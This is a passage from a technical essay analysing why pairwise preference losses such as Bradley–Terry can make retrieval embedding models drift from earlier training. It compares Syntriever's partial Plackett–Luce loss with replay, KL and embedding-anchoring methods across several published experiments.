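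| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.513 |
| 0.1 × difference | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 × difference | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.0001 |

The smaller movement separates the two relevant passages, as intended, and leaves the unrelated one far below both. After the larger movement, the loss is close to its minimum, but the unrelated passage outranks a relevant one. The preferred passage is still first, so a test that checked only the top result would miss the problem.

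The example is close to a worst case. The unrelated passage has a similarity of 0.81 to the preferred one and, seen from the query, lies directly beyond it. Real embedding spaces have far more room for vectors to point in different directions. In 768 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. Preferences may also involve only a few directions. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) models the preferences people hold on a topic as a small subspace of the embedding. If $c^+-c^-$ lay entirely in such a subspace, most unrelated passages would hardly move relative to the query. But ordinary embeddings mix preference with other features such as wording, according to the same paper, so the difference between two real passages will usually contain both.

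Search is also unusually sensitive to rare cases. Among 21 million random vectors, the one most aligned with a given direction would have a dot product of around 0.2 with it, and real passages cluster much more than random vectors do. Still, a gain of that size can carry a passage into the top ten only if it is already fairly close to the query.

### The push fades

The more serious objection is that the weight $w$ shrinks as the margin grows, so one pair alone would hardly make the unrelated passage as similar to the query as the dispreferred one. In the example, the two become equally similar when the margin is about 0.37. By then $\sigma(-m/\tau)$ has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.0006, so the push is more than 600 times weaker than at the start. With a small constant learning rate and only the query moving, reaching that margin would take roughly 160 times as many updates as the movement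 of 0.1 in the table.

The push fades so quickly because the temperature is low. At $\tau=1$, $\sigma(-m/\tau)$ would still be 0.41 at the same margin. The low temperature also makes the early steps much larger.

Real training uses many pairs, however. FiQA, a set of financial questions that Kim and Baek trained on, has 14,167 training queries, so ten pairs per query come to about 142,000 comparisons. Each pair that the model still gets wrong pushes at full strength, however settled the other pairs are. And since all texts share the encoder's weights, a step on one query moves the embedding of another text $x$ by approximately

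$$\eta w\,J_xJ_q^\top(c^+-c^-)$$

where $J_q$ and $J_x$ describe how the two embeddings respond to small changes in the weights. (This counts only the part of the gradient that passes through the query.) It is the same kind of interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between invented and real places.

Whether these movements accumulate depends on what the pairs have in common. A hundred unit steps in random directions move a vector about 10 units from its start, while a hundred in the same direction move it 100. If the judge tends to prefer longer passages, for example, many of the differences will share a component and the steps will add up. But the encoder can also learn that preference from the early pairs and apply it to the later ones, whose margins then grow before training reaches them, so they produce smaller steps.

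The optimiser also affects the size of each update. Kim and Baek used Adam, which divides each update by the recent typical size of the gradient. If the gradients of all pairs shrink together, Adam offsets much of the shrinkage, so a weight of 0.0006 doesn't necessarily make the update 600 times smaller.

Some evidence from language models suggests that many small updates can move items that never appear in the data. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens absent from the fine-tuning data, which accumulate small updates in a shared direction. This is only an analogy for passage embeddings, because the softmax in ordinary fine-tuning includes absent tokens directly, while the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't include absent passages.

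This mechanism is possible, but the size of its effect in a real search model is unknown. Kim and Baek compared search scores with and without unrelated passages in the preference loss, but they didn't report whether queries had moved towards unrelated passages. A fairly simple check would be to record the similarity between held-out queries and a random sample of passages before and after training, and see whether the passages with positive $n\cdot(c^+-c^-)$ are the ones that become more similar to the queries.

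### Pushing along the pull and across it

The difference $c^+-c^-$ combines a pull towards one passage with a push away from another, and the two rarely point the same way. *SUPCLAP* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in models that match sounds with captions, splitting the push from each negative into parts parallel and perpendicular to the pull. The parallel part mostly changes how fast a caption approaches its matching sound. The perpendicular part carries information about the negatives that the pull doesn't contain, but it also moves the caption sideways.

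In the three-dimensional example, moving $q$ along its own direction has no effect after rescaling, so only the second and third coordinates matter. In those coordinates, the pull from $c^+$ is $(0.60,\,0)$ and the push from $c^-$ is $(0.20,\,-0.593)$, so the push is mostly perpendicular to the pull.

This sideways part doesn't raise the query's similarity to the unrelated passage $n$, whose third coordinate is 0, but it can raise its similarity to other passages. A second unrelated passage, at $(0.30,\,0,\,-0.954)$, has a similarity of only 0.24 to the preferred passage. Because it lies on the opposite side from $c^-$, the larger movement in the table raises its similarity to the query from 0.30 to 0.52, above the dispreferred passage's 0.47.

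Luo and colleagues dampen the sideways part with a second contrastive loss. They compute it from an extra point, placed a distance $R$ along the line from the caption embedding $t$ to its matching sound $a^+$. In the gradient of this extra loss, the parallel part of the push keeps its full size, while the perpendicular part shrinks by the factor

$$1-\frac{R}{\|a^+-t\|}$$

The model learns $R$ during training. On AudioCaps, a set of about 49,000 ten-second clips, the best version ranked the right sound first for 44.3% of captions, against 41.8% for plain InfoNCE, averaged over five runs each. Simply giving the pull more weight lowered the score to 39.2% in a single comparison, so the gain doesn't seem to come from a stronger pull. Choosing checkpoints by their test-set scores probably inflated all of these figures somewhat.

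Luo and colleagues use "drift" to mean straying from the direct path towards the matching sound, not moving away from an earlier model. They trained with InfoNCE and batches of 24, where sideways pushes from different negatives partly cancel. A Bradley–Terry step has only one negative, so nothing within that step offsets its sideways push. Drift could therefore be worse with preference pairs, but their experiments don't include any.

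### How much repulsion an image generator tolerates

In *FlowCPO*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly training pushes a model away from dispreferred examples, though they studied image generators rather than encoders. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which produces an image by gradually transforming random noise. For each prompt, they generated 16 images and kept the best and worst according to GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the combination of objects described in the prompt. Training reduced the model's prediction error on the preferred images. The repulsive versions also increased its error on the dispreferred images, with a weight of 0.1, 1 or 10.

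The table gives GenEval scores and three measures of general image quality that this training did not use. All results use the middle of three guidance settings, which control how closely the generator follows the prompt.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.59 | 22.28 | 5.38 | 0.71 |
| Preferred images only | 0.72 | 22.50 | 5.41 | 1.03 |
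| Repulsion, weight 0.1 | 0.77 | 22.48 | 5.37 | 1.07 |
| Repulsion, weight 1 | 0.70 | 21.39 | 4.70 | −0.28 |
| Repulsion, weight 10 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

Mild repulsion was harmless and perhaps slightly useful. At a weight of 1, the model still beat the original on the test it was trained for, but its images were worse on all three quality measures. At a weight of 10, training collapsed. This isn't specific to repulsion, because a version that learned from the dispreferred images by attraction also diverged at that weight.

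This repulsion lacks the sigmoid factor of the Bradley–Terry loss, so it never fades. The loss can keep falling as the error on dispreferred images grows without limit. The experiment supports the claim that the amount of repulsion matters, but it omits the sigmoid factor that protects a Bradley–Terry model.

Another of their comparisons keeps that protection by using FlowDPO, a version of DPO for these generators with both the sigmoid and a frozen reference model. Han and colleagues trained with it on pairs they had selected using three measures of general preference. The model's ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 1.04, but its GenEval score fell from 0.59 to 0.39. Training on only the preferred images from the same pairs raised ImageReward to 1.06 and GenEval to 0.69. So the data alone can't have caused the drop, and something in the pairwise loss or its settings must have contributed.

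Even there, the same FlowDPO model got better at rendering text, so the damage was not general. The GenEval score also held up when Han and colleagues trained FlowDPO on pairs chosen for text rendering (0.58) or on a public set of human preferences (0.61). A pairwise loss with a fading push can evidently damage an ability outside its training signal, at least in an image generator. Han and colleagues measured the images and not the internal representations, so the cause may differ from the one Kim and Baek describe.

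## Adding unrelated passages to the preference loss: the Syntriever experiment

If a Bradley–Terry loss does damage because it leaves out unrelated passages, including them should reduce the damage. Kim and Baek did this in Syntriever, with a loss that ranks the unrelated passages in the batch below both passages of the preference pair. On two of the three datasets they tested, this loss scored 6 to 7 points higher than plain Bradley–Terry training. Their explanation for the gap is consistent with the arithmetic of the loss, but several other explanations fit too.

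### The distillation stage

Syntriever starts from E5, a pretrained encoder with roughly 125 million parameters. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022), which introduced E5, describes training on pairs of texts from the web, with in-batch negatives and a batch size of 32,768.

For each training query, Kim and Baek had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write a step-by-step breakdown of the query, a passage that answers it, and a passage that is plausible but irrelevant. They then had GPT-4o check whether its answer passage was relevant, and used the passages that failed as hard negatives instead of positives. About 15% of the answer passages failed for HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, and a few percent failed for the other datasets.

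A query therefore has up to three positives: the passage that people labelled as relevant, the answer passage and the breakdown. The loss adds up their exponentiated scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P}e^{s(q,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{t\in T}e^{s(q,t)/\tau}}$$

Here $P$ is the set of positives for this query and $T$ is the set of all texts in the batch, four for each of 60 queries.

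Kim and Baek intend this loss to cluster the positives around the query, but it can be small without a tight cluster, because one very close positive is enough to make the upper sum large. If the three positives have similarities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, then at $\tau=0.05$ the closest gets 87% of the total pull, the next 12% and the farthest 2%. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, analyse a loss of this form and also conclude that it concentrates on a few dominant positives. So the arrangement that the alignment stage might damage may be looser than a tight cluster. Distillation still raised nDCG@10 by 1.9 to 5.6 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) on all five datasets where Kim and Baek tested it separately.

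### Deriving the partial Plackett–Luce loss

In the alignment stage, GPT-4o judges the ten pairs from each query's top five passages. The prompt allows only "Passage #1" or "Passage #2" as an answer, so there are no ties. Each training batch contains 100 queries with one pair each, so every query has its own preferred passage $c^+$ and dispreferred passage $c^-$, plus 198 passages from other queries.

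Kim and Baek assume that the right ranking puts $c^+$ first, $c^-$ second and the 198 others after them in any order. The Plackett–Luce model only assigns probabilities to complete rankings, so the probability of this partial one is the sum over every complete ranking that starts with $c^+$ and then $c^-$. Write $z_+$ and $z_-$ for the exponentiated scores $e^{s/\tau}$ of the two passages, $z_3,\dots,z_{200}$ for those of the others in a given order, and $N$ for the sum of the others. One complete ranking has the probability

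$$\frac{z_+}{z_++z_-+N}\times\frac{z_-}{z_-+N}\times\prod_{m=3}^{200}\frac{z_m}{\sum_{j=m}^{200}z_j}$$

The first two factors contain the other passages only through $N$, which doesn't depend on their order, so they come out of the sum. The remaining product is the Plackett–Luce probability of one particular ranking of the 198 others. Summed over all possible rankings, these probabilities add up to 1. That leaves

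$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\log\underbrace{\frac{z_+}{z_++z_-+N}}_{p_1(c^+)}-\log\underbrace{\frac{z_-}{z_-+N}}_{p_2(c^-)}$$

The planet passages show this on a small scale. If we add a passage about tax law, with a similarity of 0.20 to the Red Planet query, and keep $\tau=0.1$, the order Mars, Saturn, Venus, tax law has a probability of 0.475. The same order with the last two swapped has a probability of 0.173, so the two together have a probability of 0.648. The shortcut gives the same result by multiplying 0.783, the probability that Mars ranks first among all four passages, by 0.828, the probability that Saturn ranks ahead of both Venus and tax law.

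The result is a sum of two InfoNCE losses. In the first, $c^+$ is the positive and $c^-$ is one of 199 negatives. In the second, $c^-$ is the positive and only the unrelated passages are negatives. Since $c^+$ doesn't appear in the second softmax, a preferred passage very close to the query can't make up for a dispreferred one that is no closer than the unrelated passages. In the distillation loss, one close positive can make up for the others.

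Kim and Baek call this regularisation because the loss has a similar form to the distillation loss and keeps relevant passages away from unrelated ones, which they say stops the model from moving too far from the distilled model. Unlike the KL term in language-model training, the loss doesn't compare the model with a frozen copy. It repeats the earlier kind of task on new data, so it can only preserve relations that the alignment batches contain.

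The partial Plackett–Luce loss also does not constrain the absolute level of the similarities. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves Plackett–Luce probabilities unchanged, and the same is true of the partial version. However, the partial version constrains more score differences than Bradley–Terry does. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the Bradley–Terry loss was almost zero after the unrelated passage had overtaken the dispreferred one. With the unrelated passage included, the loss would have been about 2.8.

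The assumption that the other 198 passages are all worse can be wrong. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that a large batch, or one from a narrow domain, is likely to contain passages that are actually relevant. This probably applies to NFCorpus, a medical collection that Kim and Baek used. It has 3,633 documents and an average of 38 relevant ones per test query, so 198 documents drawn at random would include about two relevant ones. The new loss still had its largest advantage on NFCorpus.

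### When the dispreferred passage gets pulled in

The dispreferred passage gets a push from the first softmax and a pull from the second. Differentiating the loss with respect to its score gives the net force

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}}{\partial(s(q,c^-)/\tau)}=p_1(c^-)-\big(1-p_2(c^-)\big)$$

where $p_1(c^-)=z_-/(z_++z_-+N)$ is its share in the first softmax. A positive value means that training pushes the passage away from the query, and a negative value means that it pulls the passage closer.

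In this example, $\tau=0.05$, as in Syntriever, and all 198 other passages have a similarity of 0.30. Bradley–Terry treats a pair at 0.80 and 0.78 the same as a pair at 0.47 and 0.45, because the gap within each pair is 0.02.

| Force on | Bradley–Terry, either pair | Partial Plackett–Luce, pair at 0.80 and 0.78 | Partial Plackett–Luce, pair at 0.47 and 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred passage | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.88 |
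| Dispreferred passage | +0.40 | +0.39 | −0.83 |
| The 198 others together | 0 | +0.02 | +1.71 |

For the high pair, the two losses are almost the same. The dispreferred passage has a share of 0.399 in the first softmax, which pushes it away by that amount, and a share of 0.987 in the second, which pulls it in by only 0.013. For the low pair, the push is 0.081 and the pull is 0.908, so the new loss pulls in a passage that Bradley–Terry would push away.

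The partial Plackett–Luce loss also changes how the query moves. With the low pair, it pulls the query towards both passages, with a combined force of 1.71, and away from the unrelated ones. The pulls towards a topic that the two passages share therefore add up instead of cancelling out.

Whether training pushes the dispreferred passage down or pulls it up depends on how that passage compares with all the others combined. At this temperature, 198 passages at 0.30 weigh as much as a single passage at 0.56, because $0.30+0.05\log 198=0.56$. If the preferred passage stays at 0.80, training pushes the dispreferred one down to about 0.68, roughly midway between 0.56 and 0.80, and holds it there. Bradley–Terry has no such floor, although its push weakens as the gap between the preferred and dispreferred passages grows.

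### The results on three datasets

Kim and Baek ran the comparison on FiQA (financial questions), NFCorpus and SciFact (scientific claims to check against research abstracts). The table gives nDCG@10.

| Dataset | Base encoder | Distillation only | Distillation, then Bradley–Terry | Distillation, then partial Plackett–Luce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiQA | 37.9 | 40.2 | 35.7 | 41.9 |
| NFCorpus | 35.8 | 41.4 | 36.1 | 43.3 |
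| SciFact | 73.7 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 80.5 |

Bradley–Terry training removed all of the gain from distillation on FiQA and nearly all of it on NFCorpus, but did not lower the score on SciFact. The partial Plackett–Luce loss improved on distillation by 1.6 to 1.9 points on all three datasets. Kim and Baek also applied this loss to the base encoder without distillation, and reached 39.1 on FiQA and 37.3 on NFCorpus. Both scores were higher than those from distillation followed by Bradley–Terry training.

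The Syntriever paper attributes this to SciFact being an easier dataset, where most of the top five passages are at least partly relevant. On FiQA and NFCorpus, many of the top five are only marginally relevant and sit closer to the unrelated passages. The Bradley–Terry loss then pushes some of them among the unrelated passages, and the model may "forget" what it learned in the distillation stage.

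The force calculation fits this well. If SciFact pairs resemble the high pair, the two losses have nearly the same effect and should give similar scores. If FiQA and NFCorpus pairs resemble the low pair, the losses push the dispreferred passage in opposite directions.

However, Kim and Baek don't report the similarities, so it isn't clear which datasets have pairs with high similarities and which have pairs with low ones. The numbers in the calculation may also be unrealistic for E5. According to the model card for a larger version, *e5 large*, its similarities mostly lie between 0.7 and 1.0, because pretraining used a temperature of 0.01. With a gap of 0.02 within the pair, the force changes sign only when the dispreferred passage's similarity is about 0.30 above that of the unrelated passages. If the unrelated passages were at 0.70, the new loss would at first pull in nearly every dispreferred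 passage, on SciFact as well. Distillation at $\tau=0.05$ probably spread the similarities out, but it isn't known by how much, which a histogram of the similarities before alignment would show.

### Other explanations for the gap

Kim and Baek measured search scores but not drift. On NFCorpus, the Bradley–Terry model scores almost the same as the base encoder, but two quite different embedding spaces can have the same score, so this result doesn't show that training undid the distillation.

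The number of relevant documents per query could also explain why SciFact wasn't harmed. Its test queries average 1.1 relevant documents, compared with 2.6 for FiQA and 38 for NFCorpus. If only one of the top five passages counts as relevant, six of the ten comparisons don't involve it, and pushing the other four passages away doesn't lower nDCG. But on NFCorpus, many of the passages that lose a comparison count towards the score. Under this explanation, Bradley–Terry still pushes good passages away, but SciFact's passages don't have to be any further from the unrelated ones.

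SciFact may also have had too little training for any harm to appear. It has only 920 query–passage pairs for training, and fewer distinct queries, compared with 14,167 pairs for FiQA and 110,576 for NFCorpus. With ten comparisons per query and 100 per batch, one pass over SciFact takes at most 92 steps, while the learning rate warms up over 1,000 steps. Kim and Baek don't give the number of passes. They also list only one learning rate, so Bradley–Terry might have done better with a lower one or an earlier stop.

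The two losses also differ in the number of negatives. Bradley–Terry uses one per query, while the new loss has 199 in its first softmax, and Kim and Baek themselves note that more negatives generally make contrastive training work better. In the E5 paper's pretraining experiments, raising the batch size from about 1,000 to 32,000, and with it the number of negatives, improved FiQA by 9.6 points, NFCorpus by 7.6 and SciFact by 4.6. FiQA and NFCorpus are also the two datasets where Bradley–Terry did badly. The effect may be smaller in alignment, which starts from a much better encoder than pretraining does, but part of the new loss's advantage could come from extra contrastive training rather than from protecting earlier knowledge. Extra negatives wouldn't explain why Bradley–Terry fell below distillation alone.

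A run with only the first softmax would help separate these effects. It would be ordinary InfoNCE with the dispreferred passage as a hard negative, with all the unrelated passages but no pull on the dispreferred one. In the low example, the force on that passage would be +0.08, compared with +0.40 under Bradley–Terry and −0.83 under the full loss. If this run matched the full loss, the partial ranking would be unnecessary.

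The preferences themselves seem to matter. When Kim and Baek replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge, the score on FiQA fell from 41.9 to 40.7 and the score on HotpotQA from 70.2 to 68.6. The unrelated passages were of the same kind in both cases, so better judgements probably account for the difference. The number of judgements mattered less, since three comparisons per query gave 41.7 on FiQA, almost as high as ten.

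### How firm the numbers are

Kim and Baek don't report the spread over repeated runs, but their tests with different numbers of retrieved passages and comparisons offer a rough substitute. Across those settings, the partial Plackett–Luce model scored between 41.7 and 42.5 on FiQA, 42.4 and 43.8 on NFCorpus, and 79.8 and 80.6 on SciFact. The Bradley–Terry scores on FiQA and NFCorpus are far below these ranges, so those gaps are unlikely to be noise unless the Bradley–Terry runs went unusually badly. On SciFact, the Bradley–Terry score is at the bottom edge of the range, and the 0.7-point gap could easily be noise.

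The FiQA baseline is less certain. One table in the Syntriever paper gives 40.2 for the model without alignment, and another gives 37.9, the same as the base encoder. The second figure might be a copying error. If it is correct, distillation did not improve the FiQA score, and Bradley–Terry then lowered it to 2.2 points below the base encoder's. The version that Kim and Baek published at NAACL 2025, a language processing conference, still contains both figures and moves the Bradley–Terry comparison to an appendix. The E5 paper reports 40.0 for the pretrained encoder on FiQA, which would make the gain from distillation only 0.2 points. NFCorpus has no such discrepancy, so it is the clearest case of the three.

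No later paper seems to have repeated the comparison. The closest studies test related losses on encoders that have no earlier alignment or distillation for the loss to damage. Wang and colleagues found that the most robust loss for training with several positives was one built from the score differences between every positive and every negative. Like the results of Liu and colleagues, this suggests that pairwise comparisons are harmless when there are enough of them.

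In *BiXSE*, Tsirigotis, Adlakha and colleagues (2025) instead use a language model to grade each passage's relevance, then train the embedding model to move its predicted relevance towards that grade. In-batch passages get a target of zero. A partly relevant passage thus has its own target, rather than being trained against a better passage. This method outperformed InfoNCE and matched or beat strong pairwise losses. The paper also cites a finding that about 70% of the top-retrieved passages in MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries, were relevant but not labelled as such. That supports Kim and Baek's premise that a dispreferred passage is often a good one, but it doesn't test their remedy.

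### Losses on unseen datasets

In a separate experiment, Kim and Baek trained Syntriever on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and tested it on 13 other datasets. It improved on several, but on ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument, it scored 38.8 against 51.4 for E5. On SciFact, it scored 64.2 against 73.1 for E5.

Those two E5 scores match a version that E5's developers had fine-tuned on labelled data, whereas Syntriever starts from the pretrained version. The table uses the E5 paper's scores for both versions.

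| Unseen dataset | Pretrained E5 | Fine-tuned E5 | Syntriever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArguAna | 42.2 | 51.4 | 38.8 |
| SciFact | 73.7 | 73.1 | 64.2 |
| FEVER | 63.4 | 58.2 | 60.2 |
| Touché-2020 | 16.9 | 28.3 | 19.9 |
| HotpotQA | 52.4 | 62.2 | 60.2 |
| TREC-COVID | 61.0 | 79.6 | 75.3 |

When Syntriever is compared with the pretrained encoder, its drop on ArguAna shrinks to 3.4 points, its drop on SciFact grows to 9.5 points, and its drop on Touché-2020 becomes a gain. Syntriever scores below the pretrained encoder on 6 of the 13 datasets, in some cases only slightly.

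Kim and Baek give no scores for distillation alone on these datasets, so the alignment stage may not have caused the decline. But that stage's loss could hardly have prevented it, because the unrelated passages in each batch came from the training datasets. Separating a web passage from 198 others does little to preserve the arrangement of scientific abstracts. Fine-tuning also lowered E5's score on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, by 5.2 points, even though it used both a contrastive loss with seven hard negatives per query and distillation from a stronger model. E5's developers suggest that the fine-tuning data covered too few domains.

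## Other ways to keep an embedding model close to its earlier training

The partial Plackett–Luce loss protects earlier training only indirectly, by adding unrelated passages to the comparison. Other methods replay the earlier loss, compare the model with a frozen copy, preserve each item's neighbours, or stop training some of the embeddings. Each method still allows some drift, and few of the experiments test the protective term by changing it alone.

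### Replaying the earlier loss

Lu, Emond and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Finder*, built a search engine for mathlib, a library of over 230,000 theorems written for the proof-checking software Lean. They first trained an encoder with a contrastive loss on 1.4 million pairs of queries and formal statements. They then fitted it to 1,154 preference triples (a query, a chosen statement and a rejected one), which they built from user votes and judgements by GPT-4o. The second stage minimises

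$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}]\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}},\qquad m=s(q,c^+)-s(q,c^-)$$

where $m_\theta$ is the current model's margin and $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin before this stage.

The first term is DPO with similarities in place of log-probabilities. Its reference margin is a constant for each pair, so it affects the size of a training step but not its direction, which is still $c^+-c^-$. If both similarities fall by 0.35, as in the planet example, this loss doesn't change either. Only the second term can protect all other statements. Lu and colleagues computed it on separate batches that mixed the original training data with new user queries.

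The contrastive loss has a weight $\lambda$ of only 0.01, but it also divides similarities by a temperature of 0.01, which multiplies its gradient by 100 and cancels the small weight. Its weighted gradient on a correct statement then has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the statement's softmax share. The preference term, with $\beta=0.1$, has a gradient of about 0.05. The contrastive gradient is therefore about ten times larger when $p=0.5$, and the preference gradient is larger only when $p$ is above about 0.95.

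The drawback of the low $\beta$, though, is that the preference force hardly weakens as the margin grows, so the contrastive term has to keep counteracting it. If the margin grew by 1, the force would only fall from 0.050 to 0.0475, assuming that the code follows the printed formula, which doesn't divide the similarities in the preference term by the temperature. At Syntriever's temperature, by contrast, a margin of 0.37 is enough to make the force hundreds of times weaker.

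It didn't do so completely. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right statement came first.

| Query type | Contrastive stage only | After the preference stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain-language version of a theorem | 66.9 | 64.2 |
| Synthetic user question | 58.1 | 54.4 |
| Formal statement with random errors | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| Unfinished proof with a description of the next step | 27.7 | 24.6 |
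| Unfinished proof alone | 8.8 | 8.3 |

For unfinished proofs with a description, the share of queries with the right statement in the top ten fell from 74.1% to 67.9%, even though the original training data contained many such queries. One possible reason is that the preference stage used a quarter as many examples per processor, which probably meant fewer negatives per query.

However, five experienced Lean users ranked the model's results for 128 real questions slightly higher. The results made their top three in 81.6% of valid ballots, up from 76.7%, and came first 139 times, up from 132. Those differences are small for a study with about 283 valid ballots. Lu and colleagues didn't train a version without the contrastive term, so their results don't show how much worse the decline would have been without it.

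Zhao, Luan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in a different setting in *Guiding Cross-Modal Representations with MLLM Priors via Preference Alignment*. Their method, MAPLE, turns a language model that can read images into an encoder for images and captions. The original model judges how well similar images and captions match, and the encoder learns from these judgements. The preference loss has no reference model, but Zhao and colleagues add a contrastive loss to prevent "excessive alignment" and a possible collapse of the features.

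COCO is a set of everyday photographs with captions, and its two columns in the table show how often the right caption or image ranked first. Winoground and NaturalBench test whether a model can tell similar images and captions apart.

| Training loss | COCO, finding captions | COCO, finding images | Winoground, image score | NaturalBench, image score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive only | 74.0 | 54.4 | 20.5 | 62.5 |
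| Pairwise preferences only | 51.9 | 52.4 | 34.7 | 77.3 |
| Ranked lists only | 57.1 | 55.4 | 36.5 | 78.1 |
| Contrastive and pairwise | 71.2 | 57.7 | 26.8 | 71.4 |
| Contrastive and ranked lists | 71.9 | 58.6 | 28.2 | 71.2 |

Caption search was 22 points worse under pairwise training without the contrastive term, but scores for fine distinctions were highest. Adding the term reversed most of the drop in caption search and removed about half of the gain on fine distinctions.

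This result suggests that comparisons between similar items don't teach the general arrangement of the embedding space well. It doesn't measure forgetting, because the runs seem to start from the generative model rather than an encoder already trained for search. The data also account for part of the gap, since an ordinary contrastive loss on the preference examples alone scored only 64.6 on captions.

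A larger pool of negatives removed the remaining drop in performance. When Zhao and colleagues added hard negatives to the contrastive loss, the model trained with that loss alone scored 75.3 on captions and 57.3 on images. Adding ranked-list preferences brought the scores to 75.5 and 60.3. MAPLE therefore shows that a preference loss can work without a reference model, but only alongside a contrastive loss that serves much of the same purpose as the reference model. *SemPA* (2026) also shows that preference training need not damage a model. It uses DPO to improve a language model's sentence embeddings while preserving its ability to generate text.

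Replay requires the earlier data or similar data. It also preserves only what the contrastive loss measures on that data, how the right item ranks against the sampled negatives. The embeddings can still move far if those rankings stay the same.

### Staying near the old similarity distribution

A KL term compares the model's softmax probabilities with those of a frozen copy, so it doesn't need labels for the old task. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, used one when training CLIP to be less vulnerable to typographic attacks. In such an attack, someone writes "cat" on a picture of a dog so that CLIP classifies it as a cat. For each altered picture, the true caption is preferred and the caption matching the written word is dispreferred.

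They treat CLIP's softmax over a fixed set of captions as the model's probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$. With the text encoder frozen, the quantity inside the DPO loss simplifies to

$$h=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\big(I_\theta(x)-I_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\cdot\big(T(y_w)-T(y_l)\big)$$

where $I$ and $T$ are the image and text embeddings. The normalising sums cancel, and what remains is how far the image has moved from its old position, measured along the line between the two captions. If the image moves at right angles to that line, $h$ doesn't change, however far it goes. DPO's built-in reference model therefore restrains one direction per pair.

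Afzali and colleagues add a second term, computed on clean images:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This restrains many more directions. For the KL divergence to be zero, the differences between an image's similarities to all the captions must stay the same. With 100 training classes, that fixes at most 99 directions for each image, while a CLIP embedding has several hundred dimensions. The KL divergence does not penalise movement in the remaining directions, which can still change the image's similarities to captions outside the list.

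In their gender experiment, they trained a linear layer on CLIP's embeddings to swap "man" and "woman" in captions of people doing various activities. For the KL term, they deliberately used captions that mention only a "person" and the activity, so that the term could preserve the model's recognition of activities without limiting the change in gender. Accuracy on activities stayed stable.

The method worked well on typographic attacks with two of the three preference losses tested. The table shows accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet. KTO labels each caption separately as desired or undesired, and IPO aims for a fixed margin between desired and undesired captions.

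| Model | Clean images (%) | Images with misleading text (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 54.2 | 33.2 |
| DPO | 53.8 | 49.2 |
| KTO | 53.2 | 50.4 |
| IPO | 47.6 | 42.8 |

After DPO training, accuracy on other kinds of clean image fell from 44.6% to 39.4% for textures but rose from 43.0% to 49.3% for satellite photographs.

Afzali and colleagues also report that their methods drifted less from the original model, in KL divergence, than training with ordinary cross-entropy did. This is partly expected, because their added term penalises KL divergence on clean images. Retained accuracy is better evidence, but the term's role there is uncertain because they varied $\lambda$ only from 0.01 to 2 and didn't try $\lambda=0$. Within that range, large values improved accuracy on clean images from an unseen dataset but reduced it on attacked ones.

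For their reported results, they also averaged the weights over the course of training, with extra emphasis on the original model. Morelli and colleagues' CLIP results showed that averaging alone can limit forgetting, but it may not explain much here. On the unseen dataset, DPO reached a clean accuracy of 62.3% with a different average that quickly discounts the original weights, compared with 61.9% with their usual average and 61.0% for the original CLIP.

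### Holding the embeddings themselves in place

A penalty can also act on the vectors directly. *REZE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted general text encoders to finance, programming and chemistry. Such fields rarely have one large dataset, so the encoders were trained on a mixture of smaller datasets for classification, search and other tasks, then fine-tuned on a target task with 100 to 1,000 examples. The main loss was InfoNCE, not a preference loss.

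Their penalty applies to pairs of matching texts. It joins the two embeddings $a$ and $p$ into one long vector $r=[a;p]$ and compares it with a target $\hat r$ from the frozen original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REZE}}=1-\cos(r,\hat r)$$

Lee and colleagues use an adjusted copy of the old embedding as the target. Before training, they find the directions in which the old pair vectors vary most and average each dataset's vectors along them. Where the averages are unusually far apart, they shrink the outlying datasets towards the median. They reason that a difference shared by everything in one dataset probably reflects the format of its task more than knowledge of the field.

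If the target had no such adjustment and all embeddings had length 1, the penalty would equal the average of $1-\cos$ for the two texts, which is the mean cosine displacement used earlier to measure drift. The penalty therefore shares that measure's weaknesses, including a tendency to miss small but harmful movements. A displacement of 0.01 means each text's embedding has turned by about 8 degrees. If two embeddings turn in opposite directions, their similarity can change by as much as 0.28, enough to reorder search results with similar scores.

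The results were still much better than with InfoNCE alone. The table shows average scores for two of the four encoders after fine-tuning on 100 target examples.

| Encoder and field | Target task only | Mixed datasets first | Mixed datasets with REZE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E5, finance | 0.720 | 0.627 | 0.772 |
| E5, programming | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| E5, chemistry | 0.804 | 0.767 | 0.801 |
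| Qwen3-Embedding, finance | 0.570 | 0.555 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, programming | 0.402 | 0.121 | 0.408 |
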